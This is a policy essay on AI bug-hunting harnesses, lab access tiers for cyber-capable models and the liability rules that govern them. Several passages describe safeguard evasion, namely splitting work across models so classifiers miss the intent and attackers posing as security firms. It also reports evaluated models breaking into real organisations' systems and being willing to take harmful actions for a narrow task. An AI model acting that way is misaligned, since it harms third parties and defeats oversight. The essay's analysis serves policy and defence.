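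The second figure would be much harder to establish, because evaluators rarely have as much time as serious attackers. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours are less than two working weeks for one person. Ten people working full time for a month would have about 1,600 hours, more than 20 times as many. Automated attackers can make up part of the difference. Anthropic runs one that can call the safeguarded model up to 400 times and go back to an earlier point when the model blocks it. But the tester also chose this limit, and an attacker with a large budget could exceed it.

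Free harnesses cause a different problem because they can make the developer's answer wrong without any change to the model or the attacker's budget. Suppose the single attacker could do very little in January because a good harness took months to build. If someone publishes one in June, that attacker can download it in minutes. The question therefore has to cover the whole period until the next planned test, and the developer has to guess what other people will publish in that time.

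Developers could base that guess on their older models. For example, if a model completed 30% of a private set of exploit tasks at release, and six months later the best public harness raised the same model to 42% on the same budget, the developer might add 12 percentage points to its next model's score. It would then treat a score of 41% as 53%, which would exceed a 50% threshold. One six-month change is thin evidence for a forecast, and harness improvements come irregularly, so the developer would need to repeat the exercise with several models and use a larger margin if the results varied widely. Even a rough margin would rest on some evidence, which Anthropic found it could not provide for its sixfold buffer.

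A developer could still skew the answer by assuming a poor or impatient attacker. An outside body, such as the AI Security Institute, could prevent this by choosing the same attackers for every company. Evaluators still couldn't reproduce some attackers' resources, especially a government's private stock of software flaws. But for ordinary criminals using a downloaded harness, the question reflects the danger better than a test of the model in one standard harness, and evaluators can answer it with experiments they already know how to run.

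### When an outside harness lifts an old model over a threshold

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a hosted model in January. The developer has set its threshold at working exploits against 20% of a set of well-defended programs, and the model produces them for 5% in the best harness available. In July, an unconnected team publishes a harness in which the same model reaches 25% on the same budget. The weights have not changed, and the developer has released nothing new.

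If the developer were Anthropic, its scaling policy would require nothing, because the policy has no threshold for hacking. If the harness instead helped people with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, Anthropic would have to cover the model in its next Risk Report, which could be up to six months away. The policy provides for earlier updates when Anthropic deploys certain new models, but not when someone else publishes a harness. Anthropic would not have to run the new harness for the report, but it promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and ignoring a well-known harness would be hard to reconcile with that promise. Under its 2025 policy, a full assessment would have been due because six months had passed since January.

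OpenAI would have a stronger reason to act but no deadline. Under its framework, OpenAI commits to following developments in elicitation and reassessing its evaluations as needed. The framework's examples of deployments that need a new assessment do not include an unchanged model in someone else's harness, so OpenAI would decide whether the harness mattered enough to require one. If it concluded that the model had reached its High level, it would need the safeguards for that level.

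Google DeepMind's alert level should have prevented the problem. At 4%, the January result of 5% would have triggered the alert and the company would have prepared for the model to cross the threshold, but at 10% there would have been no alert. The framework lets Google DeepMind test more often or lower the alert level when progress is faster than expected, but the July harness would not by itself require the company to test again.

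The European Code is the clearest on this point. Once a signatory had good reason to believe the July result, its January argument for the model's safety would no longer hold, and it would have to update its report on the model without waiting for the next scheduled update.

None of these documents places a duty on the team that published the harness. Even if the developer had published the harness, its scaling policy would not have called for a review of the code before release, unless the harness was part of a product that OpenAI counted as a new agentic system.

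If a model is released in January and a new harness for it appears in July, a developer that hosts the model can at least tighten its safeguards then. The developer of an open-weight model has to allow for that later harness before the January release, while it can still choose not to release the model.

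## Who gets the model, who gets the tools, and who may sell the two together

A developer that hosts its model can tighten the safeguards later because it never hands the model over. Anthropic's and OpenAI's access tiers don't give anyone the weights. Even their most trusted customers send requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. Approved customers get permission to make certain requests, and the developer can revoke that permission.

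| | Public harness | Hosted model access | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can restrict it? | The author, until publication; after that, a licence binds only people who obey it | The developer, the cloud company, or a government that orders them to | The developer, until release |
| Can anyone watch its use? | Not the author, though the host of any model it calls sees the requests | Yes, the host can | Not the developer, though a cloud company may notice heavy computing on rented machines |
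| Can anyone withdraw it? | No, because copies outlast the original | Yes | No |
| What does a copy cost? | A download, or a little work to rebuild it | There is nothing to copy, but people can share or steal logins | A large download, plus the hardware to run it |

Knostic, a security company, invites open-source maintainers to copy its bug-hunting harness, OpenAnt, and run it themselves. If Knostic deleted the repository, people would keep their copies. Others can build their own harnesses, which one user in the forum discussion that binyu started said had carried a "significant cost" only two years earlier. Hosted access is the only item in the table that a lab can still withhold after release, and both labs have based their rules on it.

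### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's generally available models block most security work, and the company loosens those blocks for people it has vetted. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October, announced the merger of Project Glasswing with an older scheme for security teams using the less restricted Opus and Sonnet models. Every tier of the combined program now includes the strongest Mythos models, and the tiers differ in which requests the safeguards let through.

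The rules below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as they stood in early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
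| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Penetration-testing firms and in-house attack teams | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security conditions | Multi-factor login, weekly replacement of API keys | Also phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound connections, background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
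| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An API key is a string of characters that a program, such as a harness, uses to identify itself to the model's host. Anyone who steals a key can run their own harness with the owner's permissions. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys and will require phishing-resistant login.

Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs outside evidence of its competence, such as recent credit for discovering a flaw or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without either can still qualify if it has been in business for a year, advertises its testing services, employs at least two certified testers and supplies a sample of recent work. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target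 approves every test in advance. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government, and the applicant has to list what it cannot do with Red Team Access.

Some uses remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can avoid this requirement for internal work. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

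These checks cover people, companies, devices and logins. For internal work, Anthropic asks applicants to describe how they will use Claude but does not ask them to name or test a harness. The published conditions would not require a Red Team member to get new approval before replacing a simple script with a system of a hundred agents.

### Selling a product built on a restricted model

The harness gets more attention when a member wants to serve customers. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, along with independent bug-bounty research. A member must apply separately for each product or service it wants to offer customers, and Anthropic classifies these by how directly the customer can access the model.

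In a managed service, the member's own staff run the model and review the results. The customer receives finished work, such as a report or a patch, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. The applicant has to explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. It must also give a security contact and the name and title of a company officer who signs off.

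In a constrained product, the customer uses the software directly but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these products only for defensive work under Defense Access and if it can retain the data. Here too, an officer must sign off, and the applicant must describe what the product does, who uses it and how. When the tiers opened in October, Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for any product, even a scanner that customers could only start or configure.

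Anthropic calls everything else an unconstrained product. The main example is a tool that lets customers write their own prompts. The company does not yet accept applications for unconstrained products. A member that serves customers without approval breaks the programme's terms and can lose access.

Suppose the three programmers with the excellent harness join the programme. If they scan clients' code themselves and send checked reports, they are running a managed service. If they build a website where a customer picks a repository and presses a button, they have a constrained product. If they add a box where the customer can type its own instructions, they cannot sell the product on a restricted Claude model. But if they sell only the harness, and each customer connects its own Claude account, presumably the customer, not the programmers, would need the approval.

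In other settings, a harness mostly makes a model more dangerous. In a constrained product, it also keeps the customer from using the model directly, which is why Anthropic allows the sale. Anthropic's review comes close to the duties that Goemans and colleagues want system providers to have, but a private company imposes it by contract, and it covers only systems that use that company's models. Anthropic also asks how the product works, but its list of things to prepare doesn't include any measurement of what the model and harness can do together.

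### OpenAI's tiers and tools

OpenAI sells its security tools under the name Daybreak and has two tiers of trusted access, Blue and Red. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and Red adds penetration testing and exploit development. By the end of November, OpenAI was also using the tiers to decide which models would refuse fewer requests for each customer. Blue customers get fewer refusals from models such as GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. Red customers can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security, but GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. Anthropic, by contrast, offers its strongest models in its lowest tier and varies the safeguards between tiers.

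Both labs limit individuals to the lower tier and verify their identity. OpenAI says individuals must also have at least one physical security key and turn off password sign-in, whereas Anthropic's published conditions do not specify a physical key. For organisations, Anthropic lists the accreditations and work samples it accepts, while OpenAI says it may ask about an applicant's capabilities, planned workflows and trustworthiness. OpenAI also considers whether the applicant can strengthen the wider security field, which leaves it a lot of discretion.

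OpenAI supplies a harness as well. A plugin for Codex, its coding agent, includes Defense Factory, which continuously scans code, investigates findings and prepares patches for review. The plugin also includes Red Team, which supports authorised attacks. OpenAI calls the plugin the easiest way to use Daybreak and directs users to the Blue and Red tiers for security work outside the plugin.

Members with trusted access may not resell it, embed it in a product or pass it to customers. Companies that want to sell products or services that use the models have to join a separate partner programme. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two options, which closely resemble Anthropic's. Partners can build the models into products with "bounded" workflows and curated outputs, or their trained staff can operate the models for clients. Under either option, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier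 cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), access to the model stays with the partner. The two labs have nearly the same rule for customers, who may buy what the model and harness produce but need their own approval to steer the model.

### Findings without the model

A lab can also run both the model and its harness itself and release only the results. Anthropic does this commercially with Claude Security, a scanner for companies on its Enterprise plan. The customer chooses a repository, and Claude reads the code and traces how data moves between files. Each finding comes with Claude's confidence that it is real, its severity, steps to reproduce it and instructions for a patch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. Since August the scans have run on Mythos 5, but a customer who asks Claude to write the patch has to use whatever model its plan already includes.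 Anthropic argued that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer a model directly, and that someone who receives only a patch or an alert poses much less risk.

Findings can still help an attacker, because steps that reproduce a flaw in one company's software may work against every other company that uses the same open-source library. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, but most companies' repositories include much code that other people wrote and still use.

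OSS Scanner, a free service Anthropic launched on 8 October, sends its findings to the people who can fix the code. A project's core maintainers have to request the service, but they don't need a security certificate. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the company looks for established projects that matter to infrastructure and user security, and considers how many others depend on them and how exposed they are to remote attack. Maintainers can tell Anthropic what to test and which inputs to distrust, and they can pause the reports or leave.

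OSS Scanner exists because people could not check the models' findings fast enough. In six months, the models produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws and people checked about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service sends the model's reports straight to the project without human review. An unchecked report does not start the usual 90-day countdown to publication, but a countdown may begin if Anthropic later validates the flaw.

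Anthropic had penetration testers assess an early version. They examined 97 findings of high or critical severity in 48 projects (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*).

| Testers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure | 85 | 88% |
| Real, but a duplicate | 11 | 11% |
| Invalid | 1 | 1% |

This is compatible with the curl team's finding a month later that most of the scanner's claimed vulnerabilities were ordinary bugs. The testers judged only findings rated high or critical, and they were not the people who decide what counts as a vulnerability in each project. Anthropic warns that the reports can overstate severity or misread a project's security assumptions. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption software much of the internet uses, was more impressed. Arapov said the reports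 were as good as the ones humans send and sometimes better, particularly when they included a working exploit, because an engineer can then verify the flaw right away.

OpenAI has a similar project, Patch the Planet, with the security firm Trail of Bits. More than 30 open-source projects, including curl and Python, had committed to take part when ITPro reported on it.

Keeping everything inside the lab makes the lab a bottleneck. By 2 November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers, according to its disclosure dashboard. Some of the others were duplicates, but Anthropic says many were waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them. Thousands of confirmed, unreported flaws would also be very valuable to a thief.

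Glasswing partners, who have direct access, found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, while Anthropic's own open-source scanning found 5,500 between April and October, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The partners' figure comes from a survey, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The partners were also examining different software, much of it their own, so the comparison is weak evidence of which approach finds flaws more efficiently. It does suggest how much work one lab would have to take on if it stopped giving others direct access.

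### Whether a public harness weakens the tiers

An ordinary Claude account keeps its safeguards whichever harness the user runs. In October, Anthropic said its general models could still do threat modeling and find flaws in a user's own source code, but that its classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests and answers, might interrupt exploit validation. An ordinary user's harness might therefore finish its search and then stall when the second agent tries to build a proof of concept. A Defense member should get past that point, but would need Red Team Access to turn the proof into a full attack.

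The harness can increase what users accomplish with those permissions, though it does not change the permissions themselves. A Defense member with a good harness will confirm more flaws, and an expert could finish some of the attacks by hand. Better public harnesses therefore narrow the gap between the lower tier and the higher one. Anthropic could measure this by running its published harness under ordinary, Defense and Red Team accounts on the same unfamiliar software, then counting the complete exploits from each. If Defense accounts with the harness produced nearly as many as Red Team accounts without it, the higher tier's background checks and seat limits would add very little protection.

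A public harness probably does more for people outside the tiers. They can connect it to an open-weight model, which can already replace a restricted one for some kinds of bug-finding. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, a better prompt and a map of the code helped weaker models much more than a frontier one. If other parts of a harness also help weaker models more, publishing a harness narrows the advantage approved customers have over everyone else. Taking down Anthropic's harness would do little to restore that advantage while OpenAnt, OpenHack and IronCurtain remain available.

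### When a harness splits the work

Each agent in a bug-hunting harness handles one piece of the job, and its prompt doesn't need to include the user's reason for wanting the answer. A classifier that looks at each request separately may therefore find no harmful intent. Anthropic bans requests "with stated malicious intent", but that rule stops only users who state their intent. Trajectory Labs' testers showed that this is a practical problem. They hid their goal by splitting the work between Fable and a weaker model, though this took a lot of manual effort.

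A host has a better chance of catching misuse if it looks at the whole account. Retained data lets Anthropic compare requests made hours or days apart, and its Cyber Verification Program normally requires that people can review what the automated systems flag. Anthropic restricts the programme on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, because Bedrock does not yet support that review. Anthropic has less data to review for customers with a data-retention exemption, so it has to rely more on having vetted them well.

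Even a complete record of one account may show only part of the job. Escape, a security company that belongs to both labs' programmes, sells an automated penetration-testing product called Cascade, which it describes as a harness. Cascade sends each sub-task to whichever frontier or open-weight model suits it best, so no single model company sees the whole investigation. An attacker's harness could work the same way, and a host would then have to judge the job from only the part it saw.

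When the labs can't tell from a request what it is for, they have to rely on knowing who sent it. Identity checks give a host someone to question and make misuse riskier for a company with a reputation to lose. They help less against a stolen login or a dishonest employee, which is presumably why the higher tiers also require controlled devices and background checks. OpenAI tells applicants that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside its other safeguards.

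### The labs as gatekeepers

These rules also determine which security companies can compete. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also need access to models. Axios noted that selective access lets the labs make money from dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities away from attackers. Both labs have since expanded their own security products, so they now set terms for companies that may also be their competitors.

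Some of those terms have little to do with an applicant's conduct. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel a company to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A competent firm might therefore never qualify because of the country it is in. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but its published rules do not mention an appeal to anyone outside the company. OpenAI does not guarantee access to customers who buy a contract, or a place or timetable to firms that apply to become partners.

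The labs reply that they are widening access as fast as they safely can. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch, even though this would affect some legitimate security work. Anthropic now says it wants to reach defenders "as widely as we responsibly can". OpenAI argues that too many defenders still lack access to frontier models, and that its partner programme lets them get the benefits through security firms they already use.

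The record since June partly supports the labs. Anthropic has published its criteria, opened its lowest tier to individuals and begun to accept constrained products. But it still writes the criteria, judges the applications and sells its own scanner. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be the ideal home for large security projects like Glasswing. If such a body also handled applications and appeals, the labs could keep their technical safeguards without choosing their own competitors.

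Firms with a good harness have some protection in the meantime. Escape stresses that no single provider powers its product from end to end, so losing one lab's approval would hurt it less than it would hurt a firm that relies on one model. Escape also says its access to Claude is for internal research and engineering teams, and that this access feeds Cascade. Anthropic's rules on outside use depend mainly on whether a firm serves customers with the restricted model. They do not clearly cover a harness that a firm improves with that model and then sells to run on other models.

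Contract terms can also favour large firms, which can insure themselves against legal claims more easily than small ones can. OpenAI requires approved customers to cover its costs if a third party wins a claim over use of the customer's credentials that broke the access terms, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt.

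## Who answers for harm when model and harness have different makers

OpenAI's access terms determine whether OpenAI or its customer pays when someone misuses the customer's login. If that person uses the login to break into a hospital's systems and the hospital loses patient records, the hospital has no contract with either party. It has to rely on legislation and the general law of negligence, most of which is older than AI harnesses.

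How much anyone could have done to prevent the break-in depends on where the model and the harness came from.

| Pairing | Who could foresee the harm? | Who could watch for it? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's harness with its own hosted model | The lab, which can test the two together | The lab | The lab, at any time |
| A lab's harness with another developer's open-weight model | Both, though the lab can test only models that exist when it publishes | At most, a company that rents out the computers | The lab and the other developer, each before its own release |
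| An outsider's harness with a lab's hosted model | The outsider knows the harness; the lab can expect harnesses like it | The lab, for requests to its own model | The lab, and the outsider if it runs the harness itself |
| An outsider's harness with an open-weight model | Both authors, in general terms | At most, a company that rents out the computers | Each author before release; afterwards, mainly the attacker |

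The law often places no duty on the people who could have acted.

### A lab's harness with its own model

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A model is essentially a set of weights, and a system is a model plus whatever people need to use it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, traces the split to the Act's drafting. Legislators first wrote rules for systems with a specific purpose, then added a section on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

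The EU AI Act has no category for a harness on its own. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* requires an AI system to infer from its input how to generate outputs. Harness code cannot do this until someone connects a model, and the two together then count as a system. The European Commission says that agents are not a separate legal category and that the existing rules for models and systems cover them.

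The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a lab selling its own model inside its own harness has the duties of both the model's maker and the harness's maker. The heavier duties concern the model. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The EU Code's elicitation provisions specify how strong a harness signatories should use in the evaluation.

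Under the EU AI Act, the lab's duties depend on what the system is for. The Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and border control, as high-risk and sets many requirements for systems built for them. Finding software flaws is not on that list, and one of the Act's recitals says that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure. A bug-hunting system is therefore probably minimal-risk, and the Commission says the Act sets no obligations for minimal-risk systems. The lab could have fewer duties for a harness that helps people break into power stations than for a program that sorts job applications.

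Scholars disagree about whether this is a gap. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the existing framework already addresses the risks of agents in principle, though it needs dedicated analysis. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg want oversight to move towards the orchestration layer, where several agents interact. A harness does much of that orchestration, so their proposal would move oversight closer to the harness.

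California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also ties its duties to models. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a frontier developer as someone who has trained one or begun to. A company that writes only harnesses is not a frontier developer, however capable its product. Anthropic is a frontier developer, but it owes a new transparency report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so publishing a harness does not require one.

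The statute addresses combined systems in one place, its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. By implication, a lab has to consider harm to which its model did materially contribute, even through someone else's harness. But the harm must include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack must also involve the model acting without meaningful human oversight, so an attack might fall outside the definition if a criminal runs the harness and approves each stage.

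California's incident reports have similar limits. LawAI points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require physical harm to have occurred, so an agent escaping a test and attacking a company will often not count. It wants autonomous cyberattacks to be reportable whether or not they do damage, and the reporting duty to cover any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. A California executive order has asked officials to recommend amendments.

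New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's definitions closely, so it too covers companies that train frontier models and leaves out independent harness authors. The main practical difference is that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

### A lab's harness with another developer's weights

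If someone connects Anthropic's published harness to an open-weight model, the model's developer keeps its duties as the model's provider under the EU AI Act. The Act excuses developers of open-weight models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Someone who modifies a model can also become its provider. The European Commission's guidelines limit this to changes that significantly alter a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They measure the change by training compute, and the Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A harness involves no training, so it falls below this threshold even if it greatly improves what the model can do. The guidelines call the criterion "indicative", so a lawyer could argue that a harness with a large enough effect should also count, but the argument is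 weak because a harness leaves the model itself unchanged.

A European company could still become responsible for a model it did not train. If a foreign developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution terms, whoever builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider under the guidelines. A small scanning company that used such a model in its harness would then have to provide the required documentation and, for a systemic-risk model, do the safety work of a frontier lab.

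The lab that published the harness has far fewer duties. The European Commission's *Recital 89* says that people who release tools or components under a free and open-source licence should not have to meet AI supply-chain duties. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four such exemptions in the Act. Anthropic's repository might not qualify, since GitHub detects no standard licence in it. But whether it qualifies hardly matters for bug-hunting, because the supply-chain duties concern high-risk systems.

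The exemptions matter more for general-purpose harnesses. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the open-source exemption "surprisingly limited" because it does not cover prohibited or high-risk uses. A third party who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that a change of use can move a system into a higher risk class, and that an agent's intended purpose is often hard to discern. Someone who adapts a coding harness to screen job applicants could therefore take on duties that its original developer never had.

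None of these rules compensates the hospital, which would have to sue. In an American negligence case, it would need to show that the defendant owed it a duty, failed to take reasonable care and caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Courts award damages for injury more readily than for purely financial loss, so a patient harmed because the hospital's computers were down would have a better claim than the hospital would for lost revenue.

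Under settled law, people generally have no duty to control a stranger's crimes, but a crime does not always excuse whoever made it easier, especially if their conduct was careless because it created the risk of that crime. Courts have not settled how these rules apply to a published AI harness, and older cases support different answers.

In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), New Hampshire's highest court held that an information broker owed a duty of care to a woman whose workplace address it had sold to a man who then killed her. But the broker had dealt with the killer as a customer, and someone who posts code publicly has no such dealings with the people who misuse it. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals, whereas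 Anthropic published its harness to help defenders.

A court would also weigh the precautions Anthropic could have taken against the harm they would have prevented. The benefit to defenders would count in favour of publication. But Anthropic had warned in April that attackers could gain in the short term if labs released such models carelessly, so it could hardly call misuse unforeseeable. Its defence would be stronger if it could show that, before publishing the harness, it had run it with the best open-weight models and found that they still could not complete attacks.

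Under product liability law, a victim need not always show that the maker was careless, but it is unsettled how American law applies this rule to software. Product liability traditionally covers tangible goods sold commercially. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms, though it suggested that faulty software might be different. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed.

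Product liability suits accidents better than attacks because, even if a harness is a product, a claim requires a defect. A harness that finds flaws as its author intended is not defective merely because a criminal runs it. The claim would be much stronger if the harness's sandbox failed and an agent damaged a stranger's server.

The EU has resolved part of this uncertainty with a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is debatable whether a free harness counts as commercial when its users pay the author for model access.

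### An outsider's harness with a hosted model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had built its own framework around Claude Code. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group's members chose the targets and approved the most serious steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

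Anthropic took responsibility for responding to the intrusions but did not accept blame for them. It described its safeguards as generally effective and said the group had got past them by posing as employees of legitimate security firms. Over ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified victims and worked with the authorities, and it later improved its detection. It did not control the framework and could see only what the group did with Claude.

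Goemans and colleagues point out that developers cannot anticipate every harness, but that would have been a weak defence if a victim had sued Anthropic for not stopping the group sooner. Liability for negligence generally depends on whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact tool. After 2025, a host can hardly claim that it never expected an attack like this one.

The victim would still have to show that a host owes a duty to strangers whom its customers attack. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that a terrorist group's use of social media services was not enough to make the companies liable for aiding a terrorist attack. That decision concerned an anti-terrorism statute, so it does not settle the negligence question. A host that had clear evidence against one account and did nothing would be in a worse position than one that had failed to notice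 the evidence.

The test incidents that came to light in 2026 involved no attacker. Anthropic had given Claude models capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a malicious package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real machines.

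Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It was committing to make repairs without admitting legal liability. In the same report, it said both companies could have checked the internet connections and reviewed the records more thoroughly.

Anthropic's explanation of the cause changed over the next two months. In July, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 31 August, blamed operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own account of them.

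Experiments supported the change. Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made it clearer that the outside systems were real, but the model's actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

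Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Either a sealed environment or a better-behaved model could therefore have prevented the harm. In American tort law, one harm can have several causes, and courts can divide the damages among the parties responsible. Neither company could escape liability just by showing that the other had also made a mistake.

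Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. Testers should keep the environment offline by default, tell the model what is out of bounds and monitor each run as it happens. The practices apply in full to partners who use their own harnesses, but not to customers whose models have the normal safeguards. Anthropic can ask this of outside harness operators because they need access to its model.

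Criminal law is less certain when no person meant to break in. Alston & Bird (2026) note that a person who knowingly did the same thing would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The Act's central offences require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company can be liable when the "actor" is an autonomous agent. LawAI thinks prosecutors have an arguable case and should test it. It also wants Congress to amend the Act to cover developers and deployers who recklessly cause such break-ins. Victims can sue under the Act, but not for negligent software design.

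A company that operates its own harness has less protection than one that only publishes the code and has no further part in its use. In March 2026, a federal court barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to help people shop on Amazon (Wu 2026). The judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated federal and Californian law, according to ICLE's *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*. Perplexity had kept using the agent on Amazon after Amazon objected. The ruling was preliminary, and Perplexity appealed.

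### An outsider's harness with open weights

The law is clearest about the attacker, who commits a crime whichever model and harness the attack involves. But it is also least useful against the attacker, who may be anonymous or abroad. If the model is large enough, its developer may have had duties under European or Californian law, but it had to perform the most important ones before releasing the model.

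In the United States, merely publishing a harness that others might misuse is not a crime. Prosecutors would generally have to show that the author meant to help with a crime. Britain's Computer Misuse Act goes further, making it an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. British prosecutors consider whether people widely use the tool for lawful work, which should protect most bug-hunting harnesses. But an author who learned that criminals were the main users could face prosecution.

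A negligence suit is hardest to win in this pairing. The victim has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The harness's author can reply that the attacker would have used OpenHack or IronCurtain instead, and the model's developer can say the same of other open-weight models. Each may be right, even if the attack would have been impossible had everyone who released such tools kept them private. As more free models and harnesses become available, it becomes harder to hold any one author or developer liable.

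### Why the June order covered models

Since 2022 the US Commerce Department has controlled exports of software specially designed to create, deliver or direct "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a device's defences to take data or make the device run someone else's instructions. Debuggers and reverse-engineering tools are not intrusion software. The related controls on technical know-how exclude information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. A licence exception permits many other exports, with tighter limits for certain governments.

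The broadest exclusion is for published software. The export rules generally do not apply to a program that anyone can obtain and is free to pass on. A harness that reliably wrote complete attacks might need a licence if its author sold it privately to one foreign customer, but not if the author published it. A harness that only found crashes would probably fall outside the intrusion-software rules either way.

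In June 2026 the US government used export law in a much less familiar way. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter on 12 June ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for all its customers. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. It had reviewed a demonstration, which found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

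The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the most likely basis was the Commerce Department's power to "inform" a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly. Four Members of Congress (2026) understood that the letter relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence and asked the department to confirm this. They also asked whether models that remained available, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. The department's export-control chief later said that no review by other agencies had taken place or been required, according to S&P Global (2026).

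On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Days later the department withdrew the remaining controls, citing its evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

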